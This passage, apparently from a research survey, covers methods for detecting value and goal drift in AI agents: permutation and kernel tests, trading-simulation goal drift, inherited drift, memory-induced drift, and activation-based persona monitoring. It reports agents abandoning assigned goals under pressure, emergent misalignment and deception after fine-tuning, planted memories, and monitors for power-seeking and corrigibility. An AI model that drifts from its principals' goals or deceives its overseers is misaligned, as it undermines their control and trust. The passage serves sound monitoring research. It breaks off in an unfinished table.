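The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 bit and is about 0.011 bits in this example. It gives more weight to changes in rare choices than the total variation distance does, which makes it useful when the rare choices are the dangerous ones. Refusals account for 40% of the total variation distance here but nearly three quarters of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If an agent that had never sabotaged a task began to do so in 2% of runs, that alone would add 0.01 bits, almost as much as all the changes in this example together.

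Samples from an unchanged instance will also differ a little, so the researcher uses a permutation test to estimate how large a distance chance could produce. They pool the runs from both waves, randomly relabel them as wave 1 or wave 2, and recalculate the distance, perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that shuffling is valid because the labels are interchangeable if nothing has changed, so a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

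The table shows roughly what to expect for the shares in this example.

| Runs per wave | Average distance if nothing has changed | Distance needed for significance at the 5% level | Chance of detecting the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 32% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 58% |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 88% |

With 50 runs per wave, an unchanged agent would still show an average distance of 0.10, the same as the true distance in the example. About 320 runs per wave would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, and about 430 would give a 90% chance. A study with ten runs per condition can detect only very large changes, such as GPT-5 mini's move to breaking the instruction every time.

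These figures are for repeated runs of one instance in one scenario. If 200 instances took part in both waves, the researcher would shuffle by keeping each instance's runs from a wave together and deciding at random whether to swap that instance's two wave labels. Runs from the same instance tend to resemble one another, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

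A non-significant result does not show that nothing changed (see the first row of the table), and a significant one may reflect only a trivial difference. Both problems call for a tolerance, a distance small enough to ignore. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests that can provide evidence that two distributions are close. The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead raises an alarm only when the distance exceeds the tolerance.

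Their test also lets a researcher check the results as they arrive. Doing this with an ordinary test would produce too many false alarms. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that behaviour has stayed within the tolerance. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes it on each new batch of scores. If the claim is true, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 counts as significant at the 5% level. Richter and colleagues tried a version with zero tolerance on models whose safety training they had partly undone. The test detected even the least altered models almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

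### Comparing whole texts

Coding every run takes effort and discards most of what an instance wrote. Kernel two-sample tests compare the texts directly. A kernel is a function k that scores the similarity of two outputs. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), shows whether outputs from the same set resemble each other more than they resemble outputs from the other set:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

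Here z and z′ are two outputs from P, w and w′ are two outputs from Q, and E is the average over random draws. For example, let the kernel be 1 when two runs made the same choice and 0 otherwise. In the product-report example, two wave 1 runs match with probability 0.54, two wave 2 runs with probability 0.4408, and one run from each wave with probability 0.482. The MMD is 0.54 + 0.4408 − 2 × 0.482 = 0.0168. A permutation test then gives the p-value as before.

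In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test for customers who rent access to open models through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests. Many companies offer the same models, and customers can't see whether a company has altered one, perhaps to save money. The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

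The same test could compare an instance with its earlier self, but a positive result would be weak evidence that its values had changed. Gao and colleagues showed that the test detects quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, and watermarking, which slightly favours certain words so that the company can recognise its model's text. Neither necessarily changes what an agent does when the product manager asks it to hide a defect. The test also detected a change in how a model continued Wikipedia articles after additional training on computer code. It can miss important changes too, because two reports can recommend opposite decisions in almost the same words.

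The meaning of a difference depends on the kernel, which detects changes in wording if it compares characters and changes in choices if it compares coded choices. Later tests for the same commercial problem focus on token probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that ranks a service's output among about 100 outputs from a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. Such a test helps researchers find out whether a company has changed the model during a study.

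### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long task. Each agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell shares. The researchers had divided the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase served one goal at the expense of the other.

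Some agents received emails and news articles that argued for the other goal, but never a direct order to adopt it. In other runs, an agent with the emissions goal first had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then notice that the fund had reached it and return to reducing emissions. Each experiment had 20 runs, and each run had a matching baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal.

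The score for drift through action compares the shares of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal:

Drift through action = baseline share − test share, or 0 if this is negative

If the agent invested 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is measured only in runs with a temporary goal. It is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suited the temporary goal, minus the corresponding share in the baseline run. An agent that ends with 45% of its portfolio in high-profit stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline, scores 0.4.

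Because negative differences count as zero before averaging, random variation alone produces a positive score. An agent that was 0.1 above its baseline in half the runs and 0.1 below it in the other half would score 0.05. Small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift, but most of the scores Arike and colleagues report for agents under pressure were too large to come from random variation alone.

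All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions simply stated the goal. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The models may have given more weight to emissions, or the messages in favour of emissions may have been more persuasive. Telling the agents that the goal was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift under pressure alone.

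Most models found it harder to return from a temporary goal, even with these stronger instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks afterwards but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted only slightly through inaction.

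To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random sentences, drift increased with the number of these messages. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that keeps buying the same kind of stock out of habit has changed its behaviour, but not necessarily its priorities. The experiment also tested only goals given in instructions, and a model's own values may be more or less stable.

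### Drift inherited from another agent

That experiment used models from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The researchers changed the score so that it described the portfolio at each step and could return to zero if the agent corrected itself. All the newer models stayed at or very near zero under 30 steps of pressure to abandon profits.

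The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step simulation in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximising profits. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited.

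The result matters for populations of agents because one instance often continues another's work. A company could test each of its models alone, find no drift, and still see drift spread through shared records. However, the models in the main takeover test all inherited the same GPT-4o mini simulation, so a different record might produce a larger or smaller effect. The effect also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues had agents sort a queue of emergency patients, with instructions to put insured patients first and pressure to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, all but Qwen3-235B recovered well.

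A model's tendency to obey instructions did not predict how well it resisted drift. When the user's message directly contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3-235B usually kept to the original goal, yet it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but had no trouble switching goals when the researchers changed the original instructions halfway through a run. Some apparent drift was probably a misunderstanding. When the instructions were less explicit, agents often wrote that they were pursuing the right goal while their drift scores stayed above zero, because it was unclear whether they should sell what they already held. Clearer instructions removed this drift in GPT-5 mini but made little difference to most of the other models.

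### Subtracting the effect of ordinary memories

Giving an agent memories can change its choices, whatever the memories contain. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* therefore subtracts the effect of neutral memories from the effect of biased ones. In one of its 105 scenarios, an agent has to merge a large product catalogue and can check the data quickly or comprehensively. The biased memories describe a user who hates waiting and, for instance, skims novels. The neutral memories are equally long and detailed but don't suggest impatience. Neither set is relevant to the task.

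The researchers counted how many of the important settings were worse than in runs without memory. For GPT-5.4, 50% were worse with biased memories and 7% with neutral ones, so the memory-induced drift was 43 percentage points. Across eight models, this drift ranged from 33 to 78 points.

Part of the effect came from shared words. A memory about a "quick" read might make the model more likely to choose a setting called "quick". To test this, the researchers paired each scenario with biased memories written for a different one, with no key terms in common. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. The figures are also worst cases rather than estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2.

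An agent in this experiment may not have become less careful. It may always have aimed to do what the user wants, and drawn the poor conclusion from the memories that this user wants speed. Memory software can encourage this mistake because it often drops the context and keeps only a general preference for speed.

### Changed information or changed aims

The same objection applies to every test of behaviour. If a trading agent sells its shares in a solar company, it may have come to care less about emissions, or it may have learned that the company's factories burn coal. Philosophers of economics have long made this point against revealed preference theory, the view that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) lists this "argument from belief" as one of the two most common objections.

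Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result about agents that may plan badly. Any behaviour fits any set of aims if the planning is strange enough. Someone who always orders salad may want salad and choose well, or want cake and systematically choose the opposite of what they want. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the aims and the planning gives an explanation of about the same complexity. Observers therefore need assumptions they can't get from the behaviour. A study of drift needs a weaker assumption than most studies, because it compares an instance with its earlier self. If the instance plans in the same way and has the same information at both waves, a change in its choices must come from its aims.

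*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that can look like goal drift on long tasks. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent no longer connects it with the object it concerns. A simple check for both is to restate the goal and name the object before the test. If the old behaviour returns, the agent had probably lost track of its goal rather than replaced it.

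In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate an agent's beliefs and values separately. The agent, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated what the agent believed about its position from its internal activations, and how much it valued each position from its moves. This let them test whether each move was the best one given those beliefs and values. In three failures they examined, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, so the mistake can be explained without a false belief or a strange preference. The method is still crude, since the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after the agent had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also say their measurements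 do not identify the cause of each failure.

Another approach is to remove the information and see whether the change remains. Geng and colleagues had models read political texts, then repeated the test with the sentences most relevant to each question masked. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83% to 90% with up to 200 sentences masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing mattered more than particular facts. The evidence is mixed, though, because the ten most relevant sentences alone changed Grok 4's position in 77% of cases.

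In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to individual memories to find those an attacker has planted. The design also suits a study of drift. They restore an agent to the moment before a decision, rewrite one memory to remove the suspect part, and compare how the agent continues with the original memory and with the rewritten one, keeping the tools, settings and random seed the same. They repeat this for each memory. If the decision changes only when they rewrite a particular memory, that memory is probably responsible. A researcher can then read it to see whether it contains a fact, an instruction or an attitude.

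Researchers can also add information to an earlier copy. Suppose that between the two waves of the product-report test, the agent learned that two customers had injured themselves because of the defect. The researcher restores copies from wave 1, tells them about the injuries, and repeats the scenario. If these copies comply in 62% of runs, the news explains about eight of the ten points by which compliance fell from 70% to 60%. The other two points could easily be chance, since detecting so small a difference with 80% probability would take more than 9,000 runs per group. If the copies still comply in 70% of runs, the news explains none of the fall, and a change in aims becomes more likely. The wording of the added information can also affect the result. Copies told that "the manager hid a dangerous defect", rather than that "two customers injured themselves", might refuse because of the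 danger or because they distrust the manager.

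## Reading values from internal activations

Behavioural tests can detect drift only once it affects an instance's choices. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for drift in its activations. The model computes these for every token it reads or writes, so researchers can score every response an instance gives in its ordinary work, without a questionnaire or a staged conflict. This also takes little extra compute. The monitor in *The cognitive companion* (2026), for example, uses activations the model has already computed, so it needs no extra calls to the model.

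Activations may also reveal a change before behaviour does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that learn bad answers in one field, such as insecure code, and then start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the models still scored 0% for misalignment on a behavioural test, but one internal feature, which responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, was already substantially more active. Misalignment appeared on the test at 25% bad examples for models trained on health advice and at 75% for those trained on code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

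Each mixture produced a separate model, so these results show that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that it gives an earlier warning as a model changes. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, checked models every ten steps during training. In 24 runs that produced misaligned models, their internal monitor flagged misalignment before the behavioural test in four, at the same check in 16, and after it in four. The monitor was usually no earlier than the test, but each check used far fewer resources. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) provides some evidence of early warning within a single task. It predicts whether an agent will be honest or deceptive from its activations before the step at which it commits to an outcome.

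### From activations to a score

A model processes text in layers, and each layer gives every token a new vector. In the main models that Nghiem and colleagues tested, each vector has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, but many traits correspond roughly to a direction, a combination of numbers that rise and fall together. A persona direction is a direction associated with a trait or character.

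Researchers usually find one by comparing two averages. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had it answer 50 moral dilemmas under five instructions that encouraged self-sacrifice and five that encouraged self-interest. Another model rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one less than 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, at layer 20 of 28, and then took the difference between the two groups:

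v = (mean activation of altruistic answers) − (mean activation of selfish answers)

Both groups answer the same dilemmas, so the subject matter largely cancels out. The difference still includes anything else the instructions changed, such as a warmer tone. To score a new response, the researcher projects its average activation, h, onto this direction:

s = (h · v) / |v|

The dot product h · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and |v| is the length of v. Sun and Zhang leave out the division by |v|, which only changes the unit.

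Suppose, for example, that activations consist of only three numbers, which average (4, 1, 2) for altruistic answers and (1, 1, −2) for selfish ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. If an instance's response at wave 1 averages (2, 5, 1), its score is (2×3 + 5×0 + 1×4)/5 = 2.0. If its response at wave 2 averages (3, 1, 2), its score is 3.4. Selfish answers average −1.0 on this scale and altruistic ones 4.0, so the instance has moved from 60% to 88% of the way from the selfish average to the altruistic one. The second number changed most, from 5 to 1, but had no effect on the score because altruistic and selfish answers don't differ in it.

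*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) turns this percentage into a personality score. If a judge rates typical answers at the two ends 10 and 90, a model 60% of the way along receives 58. The paper reports that these scores change much less than questionnaire scores when the questions are reworded. A stable score is useful for studying drift only if it also responds to real changes, so a researcher should first test it on instances altered on purpose. The method also limits the percentage to the range 0 to 100, which would hide any movement beyond the two averages.

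### The Assistant Axis

A researcher can also look for the main ways a model's character varies, without choosing a trait in advance. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for each role. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A second model removed responses that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes still described itself as an AI.

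Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors. They call the result persona space. Its leading component was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the evaluator end. On the other components, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

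They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average of the vectors for roles it played fully. To test whether the axis influences behaviour, they steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to their activations as they wrote. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to invent a name or a life history, while steering towards it made them less likely to comply when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona. A gentler version, which only stopped activations from falling below a typical level on the axis, cut harmful responses to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

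To see how conversations move a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed within their usual range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The same pattern appeared in all three models, whichever of three AIs played the user.

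Most of this movement was probably temporary. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous response. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept a model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience drew it away. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After a series of practical questions, its score returned to the usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A low score in one conversation is therefore weak evidence of value drift.

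Lu and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts harmful replies. They created 2,750 openings by combining each role with ten harmless questions, and followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The further the model's first response was from the assistant end, the more often its second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful replies between openings. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the rate of harmful replies depended heavily on the role. Demons gave more harmful replies than angels, although both were about equally far from the assistant end.

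The evidence on replies that are merely out of character comes from case studies. In one, Qwen's score fell during a long discussion of AI consciousness, and Qwen called a user with worried relatives "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the conversation and kept the score in its usual range, Qwen was more cautious. Such cases show that low scores and strange replies can occur together, but not how often they do.

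### An altruism direction in games

The Assistant Axis measures distance from a default character, but a direction for a single trait might track a change in priorities more closely. Sun and Zhang tested their altruism direction in six games. In the dictator game, for example, the model receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give another player. When the instructions encouraged altruism, projections onto the direction rose, and the model generally behaved more generously. When they encouraged self-interest, the projections were about the same as with no instructions. The model may already have been selfish by default, or selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. If so, the projections could miss a drift towards selfishness.

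Steering affected the model's choices as well as its words. Adding three times the altruism direction raised the average gift in the dictator game from 15 to 55 dollars. Subtracting the direction had weaker effects, and subtracting more than twice the direction increased the gifts. In some games, steering changed the model's words more than its choices. When the model decided how much to pay a player for a loss it had caused, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings of its answers but increased the payment by only 50%.

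In several games, steering the model towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. In one, the model could invest money with a partner who had previously kept everything. When steered, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but invested less, recommending a cautious sum of around 30 dollars. A researcher who used the forgiveness direction to monitor agents could report growing forgiveness while the agents were becoming harder on those who had wronged them.

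The examples used to build a direction may explain part of the problem. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions from descriptions of risk-taking people and of broad personality types, then used them to steer four small models. None of these directions had a clear effect on how the models played two gambling games. Directions built from the models' own risky and cautious moves always did, but kept only 7% of their effect when used in the other game. A direction that fails to change behaviour might still correlate with it, but a researcher who wants to track behaviour would do better to build the direction from choices in several tasks and test it on a new one.

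Sun and Zhang also built a direction for how altruistic the model expects other players to be. Steering with it changed the model's predictions about others more than steering with the original altruism direction did, so the two are at least partly distinct. Tracking both might help separate changes in an agent's aims from changes in its beliefs. If an agent gives less because it now expects others to be selfish, its activations might shift mainly along the second direction.

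### Projecting a whole population

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on the same weights, each with its own long-term memory. At each wave, a researcher copies each agent's saved state, gives all the copies the same prompts, and projects their activations onto the chosen directions. The prompts have to be the same because the topic of a conversation strongly affects the score. Otherwise an agent that comforts distressed customers would seem to have drifted further than one that fixes code. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 prompts on technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, none of which mentioned the traits they were measuring.

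As with surveys, the prompts should all be in the same language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares directions for the assistant character in English and other languages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity to English was 0.92 for the closest group of languages and 0.71 for the furthest.

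Researchers can read activations at the last token of the prompt, as Nghiem and colleagues did, or average them over the response, as Sun and Zhang did. The model has not yet sampled any tokens at the end of the prompt, so repeated readings of one instance are almost identical, and nearly all the spread between instances reflects real differences. Many of these differences may be trivial, however, because any difference in memory can move the score a little. Researchers should therefore compare the working agents with instances that hold neutral memories of similar length, as well as with fresh-instance controls. Averages over responses contain more sampling noise, but they also reflect how the instance answers.

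The mean, spread and tails of the scores can each reveal a different change. For example, suppose that 1,000 readings from fresh instances have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, with all the variation due to sampling. Of 1,000 working agents, 970 still match the fresh instances, but the scores of the other 30 have fallen by 5 points. The population's mean falls only to 9.85, and its standard deviation rises to about 1.3. The change is clearest in the lower tail, where about 40 of the agents score below 7.7, compared with about 10 of the 1,000 readings from fresh instances. The researcher could then read those 40 agents' memories and test their behaviour, expecting about ten of them to have scored that low by chance.

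Using several directions works better than using one. Nghiem and colleagues measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. A statistical model combining all seven missed 1.8% of the checks at which a model was misaligned and raised false alarms at 2.0% of the others. A single score summarising the main direction of change missed 18.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. They fitted the statistical model to training runs whose outcomes they already knew. To build one for a population of agents, a company would first need examples of agents that had drifted, which it could create by planting memories.

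No published study appears to have projected a large population of instances in this way and followed it over time. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They put 50 agents with different personas and their own memories into a simulated world with three social platforms, and ran that world ten times from the same starting point. They scored every message on 240 traits, 11 emotions and the Assistant Axis. However, they did this by passing the text through two other models, so they did not measure the agents' own activations. They also scored free conversation instead of answers to the same prompts, and wanted to know which agents would keep talking to each other, not whether the population's values had drifted.

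One of their experiments does bear on drift. They gave agents another agent's memory and conversation history but kept the original persona instructions. On average, the agents' scores on the Assistant Axis moved 92% of the way towards the other agent's, and their trait profiles moved 53% of the way. When agents received another agent's persona instructions instead, their trait profiles hardly moved. These averages come from only four agents with a new history and two with new instructions, but they suggest that an agent's accumulated memory and history can change such scores substantially.

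### What a projection can miss

Persona space covers only part of a model's internal activity. Across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, its components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses, so a low share is expected. They also suspect that their 275 roles left out some aspects of character, and an instance could change in one of those without affecting its score.

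The same axis can also be computed in more than one reasonable way. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play responses and uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the one true direction. The comparison of languages described above used only five roles at the far end of the Assistant Axis, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the published one. The two directions are about 34 degrees apart, enough for two teams to report different amounts of drift from the same activations.

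Any fixed direction misses changes at right angles to it, like the change in the second number in the example above. An agent could come to care more about its own survival while its altruism score stayed the same. Measuring the total distance an instance has moved would detect this, but would not show what had changed. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, can instead break activations down into a large number of features without being told what to look for, though someone still has to work out what each feature means. Wang and colleagues found their feature by searching 2.1 million for those that had become more active after training. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on traits such as risk-taking and altruism. It found that directions gave better control over a trait chosen in advance, while autoencoders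 could also find traits that nobody had specified.

An instance may move far from the default persona without having new aims. It may only be playing a part or using a gentler tone, as in the persona drift that Ding and colleagues measured. Nghiem and colleagues tested this more directly by training models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and on harmless answers to the same questions. In the Llama model, the harmless training moved the scores 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but fewer than 0.5% of answers were misaligned in all the models with harmless training.

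Finally, the method requires access to a model's weights, or at least to its activations. Developers can use it on their own models, but outside researchers can use it only on open ones. After an update to the weights, the old direction may no longer mean the same thing. None of the three models in Lu and colleagues' study was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering. For closed models, outsiders can ask a judge model to score the text, as Ding and colleagues did, or pass the text through an open model, as Alisch and colleagues did. Both methods rely on the text alone, so they can't detect a change before it affects the text.

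## The view that one instance has no settled values to measure

An instance's scores on surveys, behavioural tests and activation readings depend partly on what it has just been reading or doing. Sceptics think this shows that a single instance has no settled values to measure. They argue that its answers change with context, so its values, if it has any, belong to the whole distribution of its responses over contexts. A researcher might instead treat the effect of context as a nuisance that better tests could remove.

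### The sceptics' argument

Language models learn to continue text written by people who disagree about almost everything. Developers then train them to act as a helpful assistant, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites research suggesting that this later training mainly changes style and leaves the values learned earlier largely intact. All instances of a model share the same weights, so apart from chance, only the context determines which of the many learned ways of answering an instance uses. There is no reason to treat the answer given in any one context as the true one. Even a bare questionnaire is a context, and one that agents rarely encounter in their work.

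Suppose an agent rates how much a customer should be told about a product's defects. Its ratings average 8 out of 10 after it reviews code and 4 after it drafts sales messages. A researcher has no obvious reason to treat either figure as the agent's real level of candour, and the average of 6 doesn't describe its answers in either situation. A score from one context is one draw from a distribution, and only the distribution describes the agent. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) takes this position on personality, describing a model's traits as dynamic distributions rather than fixed quantities.

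People vary between situations too. Someone may be frank with friends and guarded at work, but we still say they have values because the pattern lasts for years. The dispute is therefore largely about how much the context determines an instance's answers, and whether anything stays the same when the context changes.

### Early measurements

Kovač and colleagues provided the first evidence on this question in 2024, using the conversations about jokes, chess and other topics described earlier. A second copy of the tested model played a human user. The researchers wrote its opening message, such as a request for a joke, and let the two copies exchange three messages. They then asked one questionnaire item, with the possible answers in random order. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so no answer could influence another.

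The paper calculates ipsative stability from a model's ordering of its ten values, and rank-order stability from the order of the characters it played. Both are average correlations over all pairs of topics.

Models from the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were steadier than those from the Llama 2 and Phi families. With no character to play, Qwen-72B had an ipsative correlation of 0.73, the chat version of Llama 2 70B had 0.47, and the version without chat training had 0.17. For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite a study that followed people from age 20 to 28 and found 0.59. The comparison favours the models, because eight years of early adulthood should change a person more than a few messages about chess change a model. A model that scores below 0.59 is therefore clearly less stable than people, but one that scores higher is not necessarily as stable.

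The results for longer conversations are harder for a sceptic to explain. When the most stable model played its characters for 43 messages instead of three, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters were converging on a similar set of priorities. The sceptical view would predict this loss of the assigned characters, but the model also seems to have had a default profile of its own. The finding comes from a single model that is now old.

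### Newer models

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests the sceptical view most directly. The researchers asked five models to choose between two options, either with no task or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. The researchers compared each model's choices between pairs of contexts, making 60 comparisons per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly in 33 comparisons and those of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, in 15. Chance alone would produce about three. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

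The second experiment fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes. The broad ordering of categories stayed stable across contexts, but the order within categories often changed, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model writing a news article treated one outcome as worth ten of another, a typical change of context would make it worth about four or about 25. The researchers conclude that a model has a "context-indexed family of stances" rather than one fixed system of preferences.

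That conclusion may be too strong. A model writing a video script has to speak as the person who will read it out, so it may be guessing what that person would say. Context also changed 31% of comparisons on factual traits such as life expectancy, compared with 40% on matters of taste, so part of the effect probably has nothing to do with values. A sceptic can reply that agents affect the world through tasks like these, and that a choice has the same consequences whether the model speaks for itself or for someone else.

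In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found that how much context changes a model's answers depends heavily on the context and the question. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a survey on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and another on subjects such as human nature and morality. Repeating the first survey made little difference to a model's scores. Telling a model that it was a philosopher did not affect the first survey and changed few answers on the second. Telling it that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed many more, notably on moral and social questions. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care shifted more than half the positions on the second survey, and long dialogues between copies of a model also shifted the answers. These surveys mostly cover beliefs about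 the world, which may be easier to change than priorities.

Evidence on whether models keep assigned characters stable is mixed. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores on a symptom questionnaire typically varied by 2% to 4% between separate conversations, but in four of five models they rose during a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, and their self-ratings stayed steady between the 6th and 18th turns. Observers' ratings of some of these characters fell, so a character can fade from an instance's conversation while the instance's questionnaire answers stay the same.

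### After an argument or a long text

The contexts in these experiments were mostly short, but Geng and colleagues let much more text build up. In the debate condition, two models took opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a question about safety. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as giving information or appealing to empathy. In the other conditions, nobody tried to persuade the model, which either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the figure online and wrote a report. Afterwards, it answered political questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics.

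The table shows how often two of the models changed their stated position and their behaviour. The persuasion figures are for the technique of giving information.

| Condition | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
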